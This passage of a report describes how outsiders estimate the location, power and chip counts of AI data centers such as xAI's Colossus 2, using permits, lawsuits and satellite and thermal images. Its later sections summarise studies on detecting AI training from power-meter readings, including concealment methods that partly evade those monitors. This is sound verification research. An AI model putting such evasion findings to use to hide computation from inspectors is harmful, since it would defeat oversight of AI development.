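The next record is the request for electricity, which the utility holds and may or may not publish. Memphis's utility, MLGW, requires an engineering study, at the customer's expense, for any new load of 5 megawatts or more. In a public statement on 5 May, MLGW (2025) said that xAI had first asked for 260 megawatts at Tulane Road and had since discussed up to 1.1 gigawatts, but hadn't made a final request. So within two months of the purchase, anyone could read on the utility's website that xAI was considering a gigawatt. According to the statement, xAI had also asked for more gas there but no more water, which fits the air-cooled chillers that later appeared around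 the building.

Large power requests can also need approval higher up. At xAI's first Memphis site, the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that supplies Memphis with power, had to approve the contract. The public broadcaster LPM (2024) reported that the board did so at a meeting in November 2024. The utility later put the supply at 150 MW, nearly all of it through a newly built substation, and said a request for another 150 MW was pending.

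Colossus 2 left hardly any trace in utility records. On 22 July 2025, MLGW (2025) announced that it was supplying about half a megawatt to the Tulane Road warehouse, had signed no new contract and was not powering the supercomputer. An outsider relying on those records alone would have concluded that the warehouse was nearly empty. A month later, the warehouse had enough chillers outside to cool roughly 200 MW.

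### Turbines across the state line

The missing power came from gas turbines. In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought a former Duke Energy power-plant site in Southaven. By 21 July CoStar News' *Supercomputer project led by Musk expands Memphis property holdings* (2025) had reported the $10 million purchase and named xAI as the buyer.

A power plant normally leaves a detailed public record. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a plant that could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant needs a permit before construction starts. In Mississippi, the applicant states the emissions it expects, and the state makes the application available for public comment, according to the *Complaint* (2026) by the NAACP, which later sued xAI. Such applications often contain blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings, according to Epoch AI.

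xAI found a way to start without one. On 25 July it told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that it planned to use temporary turbines until it had a permit for a permanent plant. The head of the department's air division replied four days later. In Whitlock (2025), *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines*, he agreed that the turbines needed no permit as long as each stayed on a flatbed trailer and left within twelve months. His letter gives the address and is addressed to xAI. It doesn't say how many turbines there would be or how much power they would produce, because xAI hadn't told him.

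The exemption was secret for about a week, until the Daily Memphian reported it in an article quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven*. The article also drew on xAI's pollution modeling for the permanent plant, which had been released under the Mississippi Public Records Act. Southaven's mayor had already written on the city's website on 1 August that the old Duke site would probably power the Memphis data center, according to the Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025).

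The number of turbines took longer to become public. xAI's consultant emailed counts to the regulator from August onward, but neither xAI nor the regulator announced them. The NAACP obtained the emails through records requests and set out the figures that February in its *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026). Congressman Frank Pallone took later counts from xAI's court filings for a letter to Elon Musk, in which he complained that lawsuits had provided "some of the only transparency" (Pallone, 2026). Other later counts came from state regulators, as reported in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026).

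| Date | Turbines on site | Capacity (MW) | Origin of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 3 | not given | consultant's emails |
| 29 August 2025 | 18 | 354–400 | consultant's emails |
| Early January 2026 | 27 | 495 | emails and aerial photographs |
| 9 May 2026 | 57 | not given | xAI's court filing |
| June 2026 | 60 | 1,445 | xAI's court filing |
| July 2026 | 69 | 1,775 | state regulators |

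Aerial photographs support the turbine count in the emails. A photographer who flew over on 31 October 2025 found 18 turbines, and a thermal camera showed at least nine of them running. The emails are less reliable on capacity, since the consultant gave 400.5 MW for those 18 turbines in September and figures that add up to about 354 MW in November. The emails were also out of date on 6 September, when the consultant described a plan for 17 turbines although 18 were apparently already there.

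The figures were still good enough to check a public claim. On 17 January 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational and was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. The 27 turbines on site could generate about half a gigawatt. The head of the Memphis utility had said in August that the city would provide only a small amount of power and that the Tennessee Valley Authority might not provide much either, according to Hardiman (2025), in *TVA likely to be backup power for xAI*. Unless xAI had another large supply missing from these records, Musk's claim was several months early. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) had made a similar mistake when it forecast that the whole facility would pass a gigawatt in February.

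The permanent plant went through the normal permitting process at the normal speed. xAI's subsidiary applied in July 2025, and the regulator published a draft permit for comment on 16 January 2026. More than 200 residents came to a hearing in February, according to a protest letter from the NAACP (2026). In March the state approved 41 turbines totaling 1.2 gigawatts. By then roughly 20 temporary turbines were already powering the data center, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*.

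The NAACP sued in April 2026, arguing that a turbine on a trailer is still a power plant. xAI replied that its turbines were mobile sources, a category meant for vehicles such as trucks and trains. On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, as Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. If the ruling stands, a company that wants to use trailer-mounted turbines in Mississippi will have to describe them to the public before it installs them, whereas under the exemption the public found out afterwards.

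Generating its own power therefore let xAI avoid some records but created other evidence. The Memphis utility had no study to run and no contract to sign, and it said it had no authority over turbines behind the meter. But the turbines came with emissions figures, gas lines and rows of exhaust stacks, and they kept neighbors awake. xAI wrapped the fence in black fabric and built a $7 million sound wall, but Gaffney could still see the stacks above the fence and hear the drone in nearby homes.

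### Buildings, water and taxes

Most sites leave a trail of permits. Local governments hold building and water permits, and many put them online. Almost every data center also needs an air permit for its backup generators, which lists their number and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough generators to cover the site's peak demand, so the total capacity gives a first estimate of the site's size. Epoch AI warns that this method is less reliable for the largest AI sites, which increasingly have far less backup power than they would need to keep everything running.

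A water permit can be just as informative. One for a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, lists a cooling capacity of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry usually assumes that three gallons per minute carry away 4,396 watts of heat, so we can estimate, without seeing the building, that it can get rid of about 212 MW.

Developers also negotiate lower property taxes in return for investment, and the local government that signs the agreement may have to publish it. Epoch used one of these agreements to study Crusoe's Goodnight data center. Tax records can be less helpful when a developer reuses a building. The factory that became the first Colossus had a 15-year tax abatement, but it dated from when Electrolux was there.

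All of these documents describe what a company plans to do, and plans can change. Microsoft, for example, paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. A permit can still describe a project after work on it has stopped, unless someone withdraws the permit.

### Lenders, suppliers and chips

A company whose shares trade on a stock exchange has to tell investors about large contracts and debts. Even if the company building a site is private, its suppliers may be listed and have to disclose their large contracts with it. For example, xAI was privately owned in 2025, but it rented turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which was listed in New York.

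Solaris told investors about a joint venture with a data center operator but declined to name the operator or the location. Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Solaris Updates Joint Venture Agreement With 'Major' Data Center Operator* (2025) reports that the contract had grown from 500 to 900 MW and that the venture was arranging a $550 million loan. Solaris called the venture Stateline Power, a clue to the plant's location beside the Tennessee-Mississippi line. By mid-September 2025, the analysts Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, had combined this information with the land purchases and satellite images. They identified xAI as the owner of 49.9 percent of the venture and expected Solaris to have more than 1.1 gigawatts of turbines running for xAI by the middle of 2027.

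xAI's own finances became much easier to follow after SpaceX bought it in early 2026 and then sold shares to the public in June. The filing for that sale disclosed plans to spend $2.8 billion on gas turbines over three years, including $2 billion on mobile ones, as The Decoder reported. So while the lawsuit over the trailers was going on, the company was telling investors that it would buy more of them. The filing also named a tenant. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing capacity at Colossus, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*.

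Chip orders are much harder to find because they are private contracts that no local office has to approve. Outsiders mostly depend on what the buyer or seller chooses to announce. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's reasoning that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running at Colossus 2. Epoch based this on the state of the turbines and batteries and on Musk's posts. Because Musk posts so often, xAI is unusually easy to study in this respect.

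Builders and developers also advertise their projects. The construction company Mortenson publicized its work on Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, and Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave the power capacity and number of chips at Stargate Abilene.

### How much the secrecy hides

Owners commonly buy land through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name, which keeps the price down and avoids press attention. MZX Tech, a Wyoming company with its main office in Texas, has a name that doesn't suggest a link to xAI, but it hid that link for less than three weeks. Brent Mayo, who signed documents for MZX Tech, was also xAI's vice president of operations. He wrote to the regulator on behalf of xAI, and the NAACP's notice lists him at the same Palo Alto address as Musk.

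A confidentiality agreement, in which officials or contractors promise not to discuss a project, can work better. Developers often combine one with a code name until they are ready to identify themselves. The agreement can keep a company's name out of a public hearing, but the hearing still has to be about a particular piece of land.

In Memphis, xAI stopped work in April 2026 on an $80 million wastewater recycling plant it had promised to build. The project manager first said that the team had been going "full bore" and later that he couldn't comment because he was under a strict gag order. xAI had announced the delay, so the gag order concealed only the reason for it.

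The site and owner of Colossus 2 were never secret. The source of its power stayed hidden for a few weeks at most, and the number of turbines for up to six months, though anyone with a small plane could have counted them during that time. A tenant's identity is easier to hide. Epoch AI finds that even when it understands a building very well, it sometimes can't tell who is using the computers or how many each customer has, because cloud companies and AI developers often keep their rental deals secret.

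### Where the records are thinner

Nearly every disclosure about Colossus 2 came from somebody xAI didn't control, whether a county office, a city utility, a supplier's shareholders or an organization that was suing it. Even in the United States, such disclosure depends on local law and the courts. In June 2026 the Justice Department intervened in the lawsuit on xAI's side, arguing that cutting off Grok's power would threaten national security. The court rejected the department's attempt to have the case dismissed, which would have ended the lawsuit that was producing the turbine counts.

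Epoch AI's database is still mostly American, although Epoch accepts smaller sites from abroad to balance it. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that the database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent, up from about 15 percent a year earlier. Coverage is incomplete partly because rules on publishing permits differ greatly between countries. Without permits, researchers can still study existing buildings, but they know much less about what the owners will build next.

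China is the most important case. Its government can tell a utility, a regulator and a newspaper to keep quiet about the same project, and residents have little hope of getting the files by suing. A Chinese gigawatt site would need land, power and cooling, just as Colossus 2 did. Chinese officials would presumably have the paperwork, but foreigners would have to start with satellite images.

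## How do outsiders measure a data center from above, and how accurate are they?

Satellite images usually show a data center's cooling equipment, though not the chips under its roof. The size of that equipment limits how much power the chips can use. Epoch AI uses the cooling equipment to estimate the building's power, then uses the power to estimate the number of chips. Neither step requires the owner's cooperation.

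### Finding the building

The search usually starts with a news story, company announcement or social media post. The New York Times, for instance, alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Once the analysts knew the county, they searched satellite images of it, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings there that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park.

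From above, data centers and warehouses both look like large flat boxes. Outsiders can identify a data center by the combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators along the walls, and a nearby substation.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a guide to telling data center equipment apart. Generators and chillers both look like pale shipping containers in neat rows, but only the chillers have fans. Cooling towers have a few very large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones. Gas turbines are bigger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks. A huge building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse. Substations are easy to spot in the United States, where they are open gray lots full of thin metal frames. In China and the United Arab Emirates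 they are often indoors and look like other plain buildings, though Epoch AI notes that cables still come out of them.

Analysts date the construction with pictures from Sentinel-2, a European satellite. These are free and frequent, but each pixel covers ten meters of ground. Analysts can see when a builder clears the land or finishes a roof, but they can't make out cooling equipment, since even a fan 5.5 meters across would fill only about half a pixel's width. At 30 centimeters per pixel, the same fan is about 18 pixels wide. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell images this sharp, and a recent one costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so analysts buy them sparingly. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists three such images for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, one of the largest under construction.

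A few dated images can be enough to catch a company exaggerating. Khazna, a data center builder in the Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the foundations weren't finished, and the steel was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the company's schedule also slipped, from operating by the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the initial phase.

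Images taken before the roof goes on can also show the floor layout, which may let an analyst estimate how many rows of racks the building will hold.

### From fans to megawatts

To turn fans into megawatts, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how their capacity depends on what an image shows: the number of fans, their diameter, and the floor space of the whole unit. It uses different models for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers. Two formulas then give the power:

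IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights, which the cooling system also removes. The system's cooling capacity is therefore between IT power and facility power. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity, normally the 1.2 or 1.4 given earlier.

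One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Starting from the fan width, the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. This is within one percent of the 212 MW calculated earlier from the water flow listed in a draft air permit.

But this only checks the cooling. By the first formula, 210.5 MW of cooling should support 175 to 210 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW for each building and doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed much more cooling than its computers need, as a reserve or for hotter chips later. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* also gives 79 MW for a building designed for seven towers. Papillion held the record for IT power in August 2024, so if its computers could use all of that cooling, the record would have started more than twice as high and grown more slowly since.

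### From megawatts to chips

The last step divides the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment:

chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside the AI servers. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the computing equipment outside them. For Nvidia's GB200 racks, the two overheads together bring IT power to about 1.74 times the chips' own power. A chip rated at 1,200 watts needs about 2,090 watts of IT power, so a building with 103 MW of IT power can run about 49,000 such chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 103 MW and about 50,000 chips for the first building at that site.

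No image shows which chips are inside. If the owner hasn't said, Epoch AI looks at which chips the company was buying at the time and assumes they went into use about three months after sale. Omaha's first and third buildings have the same estimated IT power, but the first has about 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, which opened two years later, has about 111,000. Assuming the wrong generation of chips could therefore throw off the estimate of a building's computing power nearly threefold, even if the estimate of its electricity was perfect.

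Product names can also make chip counts ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two of its B200 chips, so a company that reports 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, it usually means 50,000.

When analysts know how many chips a data center has, they calculate its power from the chip count instead of the reverse. Epoch AI considers this more reliable than counting fans, but chip counts are harder to get.

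### How far off the estimates are

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI hardware, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists, which reports their view, thinks images are still good enough for broad estimates of capacity. Both views seem right, because estimates of the number of chips depend heavily on evidence other than images, but estimates of power have held up fairly well.

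Depending on how the operator runs a cooling unit, its true capacity can be up to twice or as little as half what the cooling model predicts. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had some other figure to compare with, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure.

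That range makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the analysts had tuned it using the same reference figures, and the largest error was higher before they did. The margin given earlier, a factor of 1.4 for 80 percent of IT power estimates, is a better guide. A site listed at 500 MW probably has between 357 and 700 MW, but one estimate in five is further off than that. In late November 2026 the database covered 96 sites, so the estimates for about 19 of them would be off by more than a factor of 1.4, though nobody knows which ones.

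Combining several kinds of evidence narrows the range. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources on power, including company statements, the cooling equipment and the chips. The resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been handed over to the customer. That is 103 MW of IT power per building, the figure the analysts were already using, or 144 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. The match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because Crusoe, the site's developer, had already reported the 103 MW.

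Colossus 2 is a better test of estimates made from images. In September 2025 xAI had 121 air-cooled chillers there, enough for about 200 MW. The filing for SpaceX's share sale later put the first group of computers at about 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets that figure as covering only the AI servers, which would make the IT power 239 MW. The chiller estimate was 16 percent lower, but xAI may have added more chillers before the computers started up in October. The filing implied 946 MW by June 2026, if xAI had finished the expansion described in it. Estimates for that date were about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the turbines.

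Images also contradicted Elon Musk's claim in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was already a gigawatt cluster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, the site had only about 350 MW of cooling. The turbine counts had already suggested that the site was below a gigawatt.

The worst published mistake was at Fairwater in Wisconsin. Epoch AI mistook the building's fans for evaporative cooling towers, so its model estimated 1.5 GW. The fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which blow air over closed pipes and remove much less heat per fan because no water evaporates. According to Lockwood's notes on large computer systems, this dry cooling handles over 90 percent of the facility. The database now lists the building at 369 MW, about a quarter of the first estimate. The analysts noticed the error because 1.5 GW was far too much for a building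 of that size, and they might have missed an error that only doubled the power.

Forecasts have been less accurate than measurements. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass a gigawatt of facility power in July 2026, but at the end of that month four of its eight buildings were running, with about 590 MW in total. The forecast for the first building in Wisconsin was only a month early, but the date for the whole site has moved from September 2027 to May 2028. Microsoft had changed its plans in the meantime, and an image from May 2026 showed new grading for nine buildings where the ground had been prepared for a different design.

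### Is anything running inside?

Chillers show how much power a building could use, which may be much more than it is using. Ordinary images give a few hints about actual use, such as vapor and parked cars. In January 2026 Epoch AI took vapor from the cooling towers of four buildings at one site as confirmation that they were operating. On 24 March 2026 Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete, but they had fewer cars outside than the first two. A month later Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, which matched two buildings, not four. Epoch AI estimates that the other two started around 23 May. An estimate based on the roofs and chillers alone would have been two months early and 206 MW too high.

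Air-cooled chillers produce no vapor, so for many sites the best evidence is heat. A thermal camera on a drone can show which cooling units are warmer than their surroundings. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, flew such a drone over a data center in Red Oak, Texas, in January 2026. An industry database listed one 52 MW unit there as under construction and due to start on 28 February, but according to SynMax's *Beyond the Visual*, the unit was already running on 21 January.

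A flight over Fairwater in Wisconsin on 20 August 2026 was less conclusive. At one hall, some banks of the cooling array were warm and others were close to air temperature. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) concluded that the hall was running at partial load, but didn't say what fraction. The hall next to it gave no strong signal. Its cooling units are on the side walls, mostly hidden from an overhead camera, so SynMax relied on Microsoft's word that it was running. A building that looks cold from above therefore isn't necessarily idle. The flight also took place near midday, when the sun heats roofs and idle machinery, making running equipment harder to pick out.

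SynMax lists the two halls at 114 MW together, less than a third of the 369 MW in Epoch AI's database. It isn't clear what SynMax's figure includes. Lockwood matches photographs of the site to a 450 MW Microsoft project. This favors Epoch AI's figure, because 369 MW of IT power comes to 443 MW for the whole facility at the usual 1.2 ratio of total power to IT power. Still, the disagreement is uncomfortably large for buildings that both groups have watched for more than a year.

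Most foreign observers can't use drones, which have to fly near the site, but they can use satellites with thermal cameras. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a company that operates such satellites, released an image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5 meters per pixel, showing heat from the cooling systems and substations. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that such images often reveal a site going live days or weeks before the owner announces it. The claim is plausible, but SatVu is selling the images. The company launched another satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends that researchers try thermal images next. At 3.5 meters per pixel, a camera should be able to distinguish a warm bank of chillers from a cold one. Estimating megawatts from that warmth would be much harder, because wind, sunshine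 and the type of cooling all affect how warm the chillers appear.

### What the database misses

When Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, or about 15 percent. By mid-September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44 percent of the worldwide total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The analysts calculate this share by adding up the computing power at the sites they have found and dividing it by the total they infer from chip sales. Both figures are estimates, which is partly why the range around November's 45 percent is wide, from 30 to 78 percent.

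The missing half could consist of smaller or older sites rather than gigawatt sites that nobody has noticed. Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and most that will never reach about 100 MW, though its size threshold is lower outside the United States. Small sites are also harder to find. Some occupy part of an ordinary commercial building, where the fans and generators don't stand out. A hundred sites of 50 MW would together have as much power as five of the largest, but none of them would stand out in satellite images.

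Some large sites are easy to find but hard to measure. The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon buildings that lack outdoor fans, so analysts have to use other evidence for New Carlisle, which had the most power in the November ranking.

The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic than Epoch AI about finding data centers from images alone. Designs vary a lot between companies and countries, clouds block the view, and many industrial buildings look alike. The Federation thinks images are much better for following a known site than for discovering a new one. The Mississippi case supports this, since the analysts recognized Amazon's buildings quickly, but only after learning where to look from a newspaper. An owner trying to hide a site would make the search even harder.

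### The commercial count

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells a much larger database, the *Datacenter Industry Model*, to cloud companies, chipmakers and investors. The firm says it tracks more than 5,000 data centers through property records, permits, power use, public-records requests and satellite images. Software compares frequent images of the same place and flags new grading, foundations and steel. This could reveal a site before anyone announces it, and lets the firm watch far more places than a few analysts could check by eye.

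The 5,000 aren't all AI sites, so the number isn't comparable to Epoch's 96. SemiAnalysis also claims to know who uses each building and how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their power between training and inference. Fans and substations can't show either, so the firm must be using other evidence or inferring it. Customers receive an Excel workbook. The public description gives no error range, and outsiders can't test the estimates as they can Epoch AI's, which come with published formulas and calculations.

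SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI have published rankings that disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports that in early 2026 SemiAnalysis put Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio, in the top two places and New Carlisle fourth. Epoch AI's data had New Carlisle as the first site to reach a gigawatt. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one site. SemiAnalysis counts campuses as one site if fast network links let them train a model together. Epoch AI groups buildings with the same chip owner or operator, usually less than ten kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them. A ranking of single sites could therefore miss the largest training run if a developer spread it over several campuses that each look unremarkable.

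## What stays hidden inside a building everyone can see?

In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all the computing capacity at the first Colossus, the Memphis site that xAI had built for its own Grok models. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using it by 1 June. In mid-June its analysts noted some new solar panels beside the building, but no major changes since February. The site still had about 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100-equivalents. Outsiders knew that this capacity had gone to one of xAI's rivals only because the companies involved had made it public.

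An image of the building doesn't show who rents the chips, how the owner divides them among tenants, or whether they are training a model or serving users. If they are training a model, the image also doesn't show which one, what method the developer is using, or how good the result will be.

### Tenants and their shares

A new tenant needs a contract and access to the machines, but no new building. Epoch AI therefore relies mostly on financial reports and disclosures to estimate how much computing each AI company uses. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025 to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

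The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. That would be roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. More satellite images probably wouldn't resolve the discrepancy.

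Images help a little. Amazon is widely reported to have built its New Carlisle site for Anthropic, so Epoch used its estimate of the site's size to judge how much of Anthropic's capacity consisted of Amazon's chips. It is less clear who uses Amazon's Mississippi site, which has about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At least one industry analyst says it is also for Anthropic, and Epoch thinks Anthropic is likely but not certain to be the only user.

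Each company's share of the computing is hard to define even when the companies are known. Amazon sells its own customers access to Anthropic's models, so it is debatable whose computing that is. Google uses its chips for research at DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and also for choosing advertisements, and Epoch admits that it can't cleanly separate the two.

### What capacity rules out

The number of chips does limit what a tenant can train. Suppose Anthropic used all of Colossus for a single training run lasting 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40 percent utilization. The run would total

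276,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is more than three times the estimate for Grok 4. In the same 90 days the site could instead repeat GPT-4's training about 80 times, run tens of thousands of small experiments, or do no training at all. StorageReview's *Anthropic signs SpaceX Colossus 1 deal for major Claude compute expansion* reports that Anthropic expected the extra capacity to improve service for paying subscribers, which suggests inference, though Anthropic could also use the building for training. The article also mentions industry talk that Elon Musk's companies hadn't been using all their capacity.

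The limit is more informative for small sites. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform only about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, an eighth of Grok 4's total. Observers could be fairly confident that nobody had trained a model of Grok 4's size at that site alone in three months. For Colossus, they can conclude only that such training was possible. Even a 40 percent error in the chip count would hardly matter, because the compute used for training there could be anywhere from zero to 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

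### Why training makes the power swing

Electricity use offers a way to tell training from inference, because a large training run makes thousands of chips work in sync. Each chip does its share of the calculation, then the chips exchange results and update the model's weights together. They repeat this cycle many times, and each cycle can go only as fast as the slowest chip.

Chips draw far less power while they exchange results than while they calculate. *EasyRider* (2026), which describes a power supply that smooths out these swings, reports that an H100's power draw drops by 80 percent almost instantly. The drop may be smaller across a whole site. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models data center demand as falling by about 30 percent roughly once a second. If one of the 103 MW buildings at Stargate Abilene were running a single job,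 its demand would swing by about 30 MW.

Inference is less orderly because users send requests at different times. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes how chips switch between reading a prompt, which takes a lot of computation, generating the answer, which takes less power, and sitting idle. The swings in different servers' power use partly cancel out. If 10,000 servers vary independently, their total swing is typically only about 100 times that of one server (the square root of 10,000), compared with 10,000 times if they all move in step.

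### Finding the rhythm in a meter reading

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether someone with a power meter could find this rhythm. Companies don't publish power recordings from whole sites, so the paper used simulated ones, with Ko and Zhu's model for training and its own model for inference. In each simulated data center, one large job took 90 percent of the AI power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt an existing model, shared the rest. The large job was either training or inference, and the detector had to tell which from five minutes of power readings.

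The rhythm of a real training run drifts, because an overheated chip or a congested network link slows every step. A standard test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 percent when it typically drifted by 0.4 cycles a second.

The authors therefore borrowed a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each. For every piece, it measures how strongly the power swings at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then picks one frequency in each piece, choosing the sequence with the highest score:

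score = (total strength − total change in frequency) / number of pieces

Strength is measured on a logarithmic scale against the typical level in the same piece, and changes in frequency are measured in steps of one-sixteenth of a cycle per second. Training scores high because its strong swings stay at nearly the same frequency from one piece to the next. Inference also has strong swings, but their frequency jumps around, so following them lowers the score more than their strength raises it.

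When set to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of recordings without a large training run, the method caught every training run at drifts of up to 0.4 cycles a second and 96 percent at 1.5, the largest drift tested. Its detection rate was never more than four percentage points below the theoretical best.

Those results are for an operator who isn't trying to hide. The paper also tests eight kinds of concealment at various strengths, and the method still caught at least 95 percent of recordings in 43 of 46 settings. The most effective concealment found, a variant tested separately, escaped detection in 73 percent of the five-minute recordings.

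A frontier run lasts much longer than five minutes, so the study combined the evidence over a day. A 1 percent error rate on each of the day's 288 recordings would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, so the combined test used a stricter standard. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. Against the most effective concealment, it flagged 44 percent of runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Nearly all the rest would have escaped detection however long the test continued. In an experiment with a small language model, concealment also required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

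These numbers are impressive, but they come from a simulation, and nobody has checked its inference half against real measurements. The method also detects a rhythm, which work other than training can produce. Testing a finished model on a large batch of questions might look much like training, and so might a repetitive program that has nothing to do with AI. Electrical equipment can also oscillate on its own. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes engineers tracking an oscillation of 10–11 cycles a second, which the data center's owner confirmed came from its backup power units. That oscillation is too fast to register as training, but the power controls on a single Nvidia A100 chip produced one slow enough to fall within the detector's range.

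### Where the meter has to be

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. An electricity bill or a thermal image from orbit therefore won't work. The meter has to be on the site's power supply or closer to the chips, and the person checking has to control it so that the operator can't alter the readings.

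Some sites will also have batteries or other equipment that smooths their demand. Utilities want this because large, rapid swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid. Southern Company, an American utility, limits swings at the frequencies typical of training to 10 MW where a site connects to the grid, a third of the swing calculated above for one Abilene building. At these sites, the meter has to be between the smoothing equipment and the chips, or on the smoothing equipment itself, which charges and discharges in the same rhythm as the chips' demand. A foreign government would need permission to install a meter there, perhaps under an inspection agreement.

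In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured closer to the chip, by clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They took 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. Updates to a model's weights were especially easy to recognize.

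*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor on the same kind of chip. To check whether an operator is doing only the work it declared, the monitor compares the chip's current with earlier recordings of that work. It caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The monitor depends on good recordings. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time.

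A probe on each chip gives better evidence than a meter at the gate, but both studies used only one chip, and a large site has hundreds of thousands.

### How much computation a meter can miss

Knowing that a site is training doesn't reveal the size of the run. Total energy use looks like a natural way to find out, since every operation costs energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham examined how far this works in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). They supposed that an operator declares some work, and that an inspector with a trusted meter wants to know how much more the machine could have done. The energy adds up as

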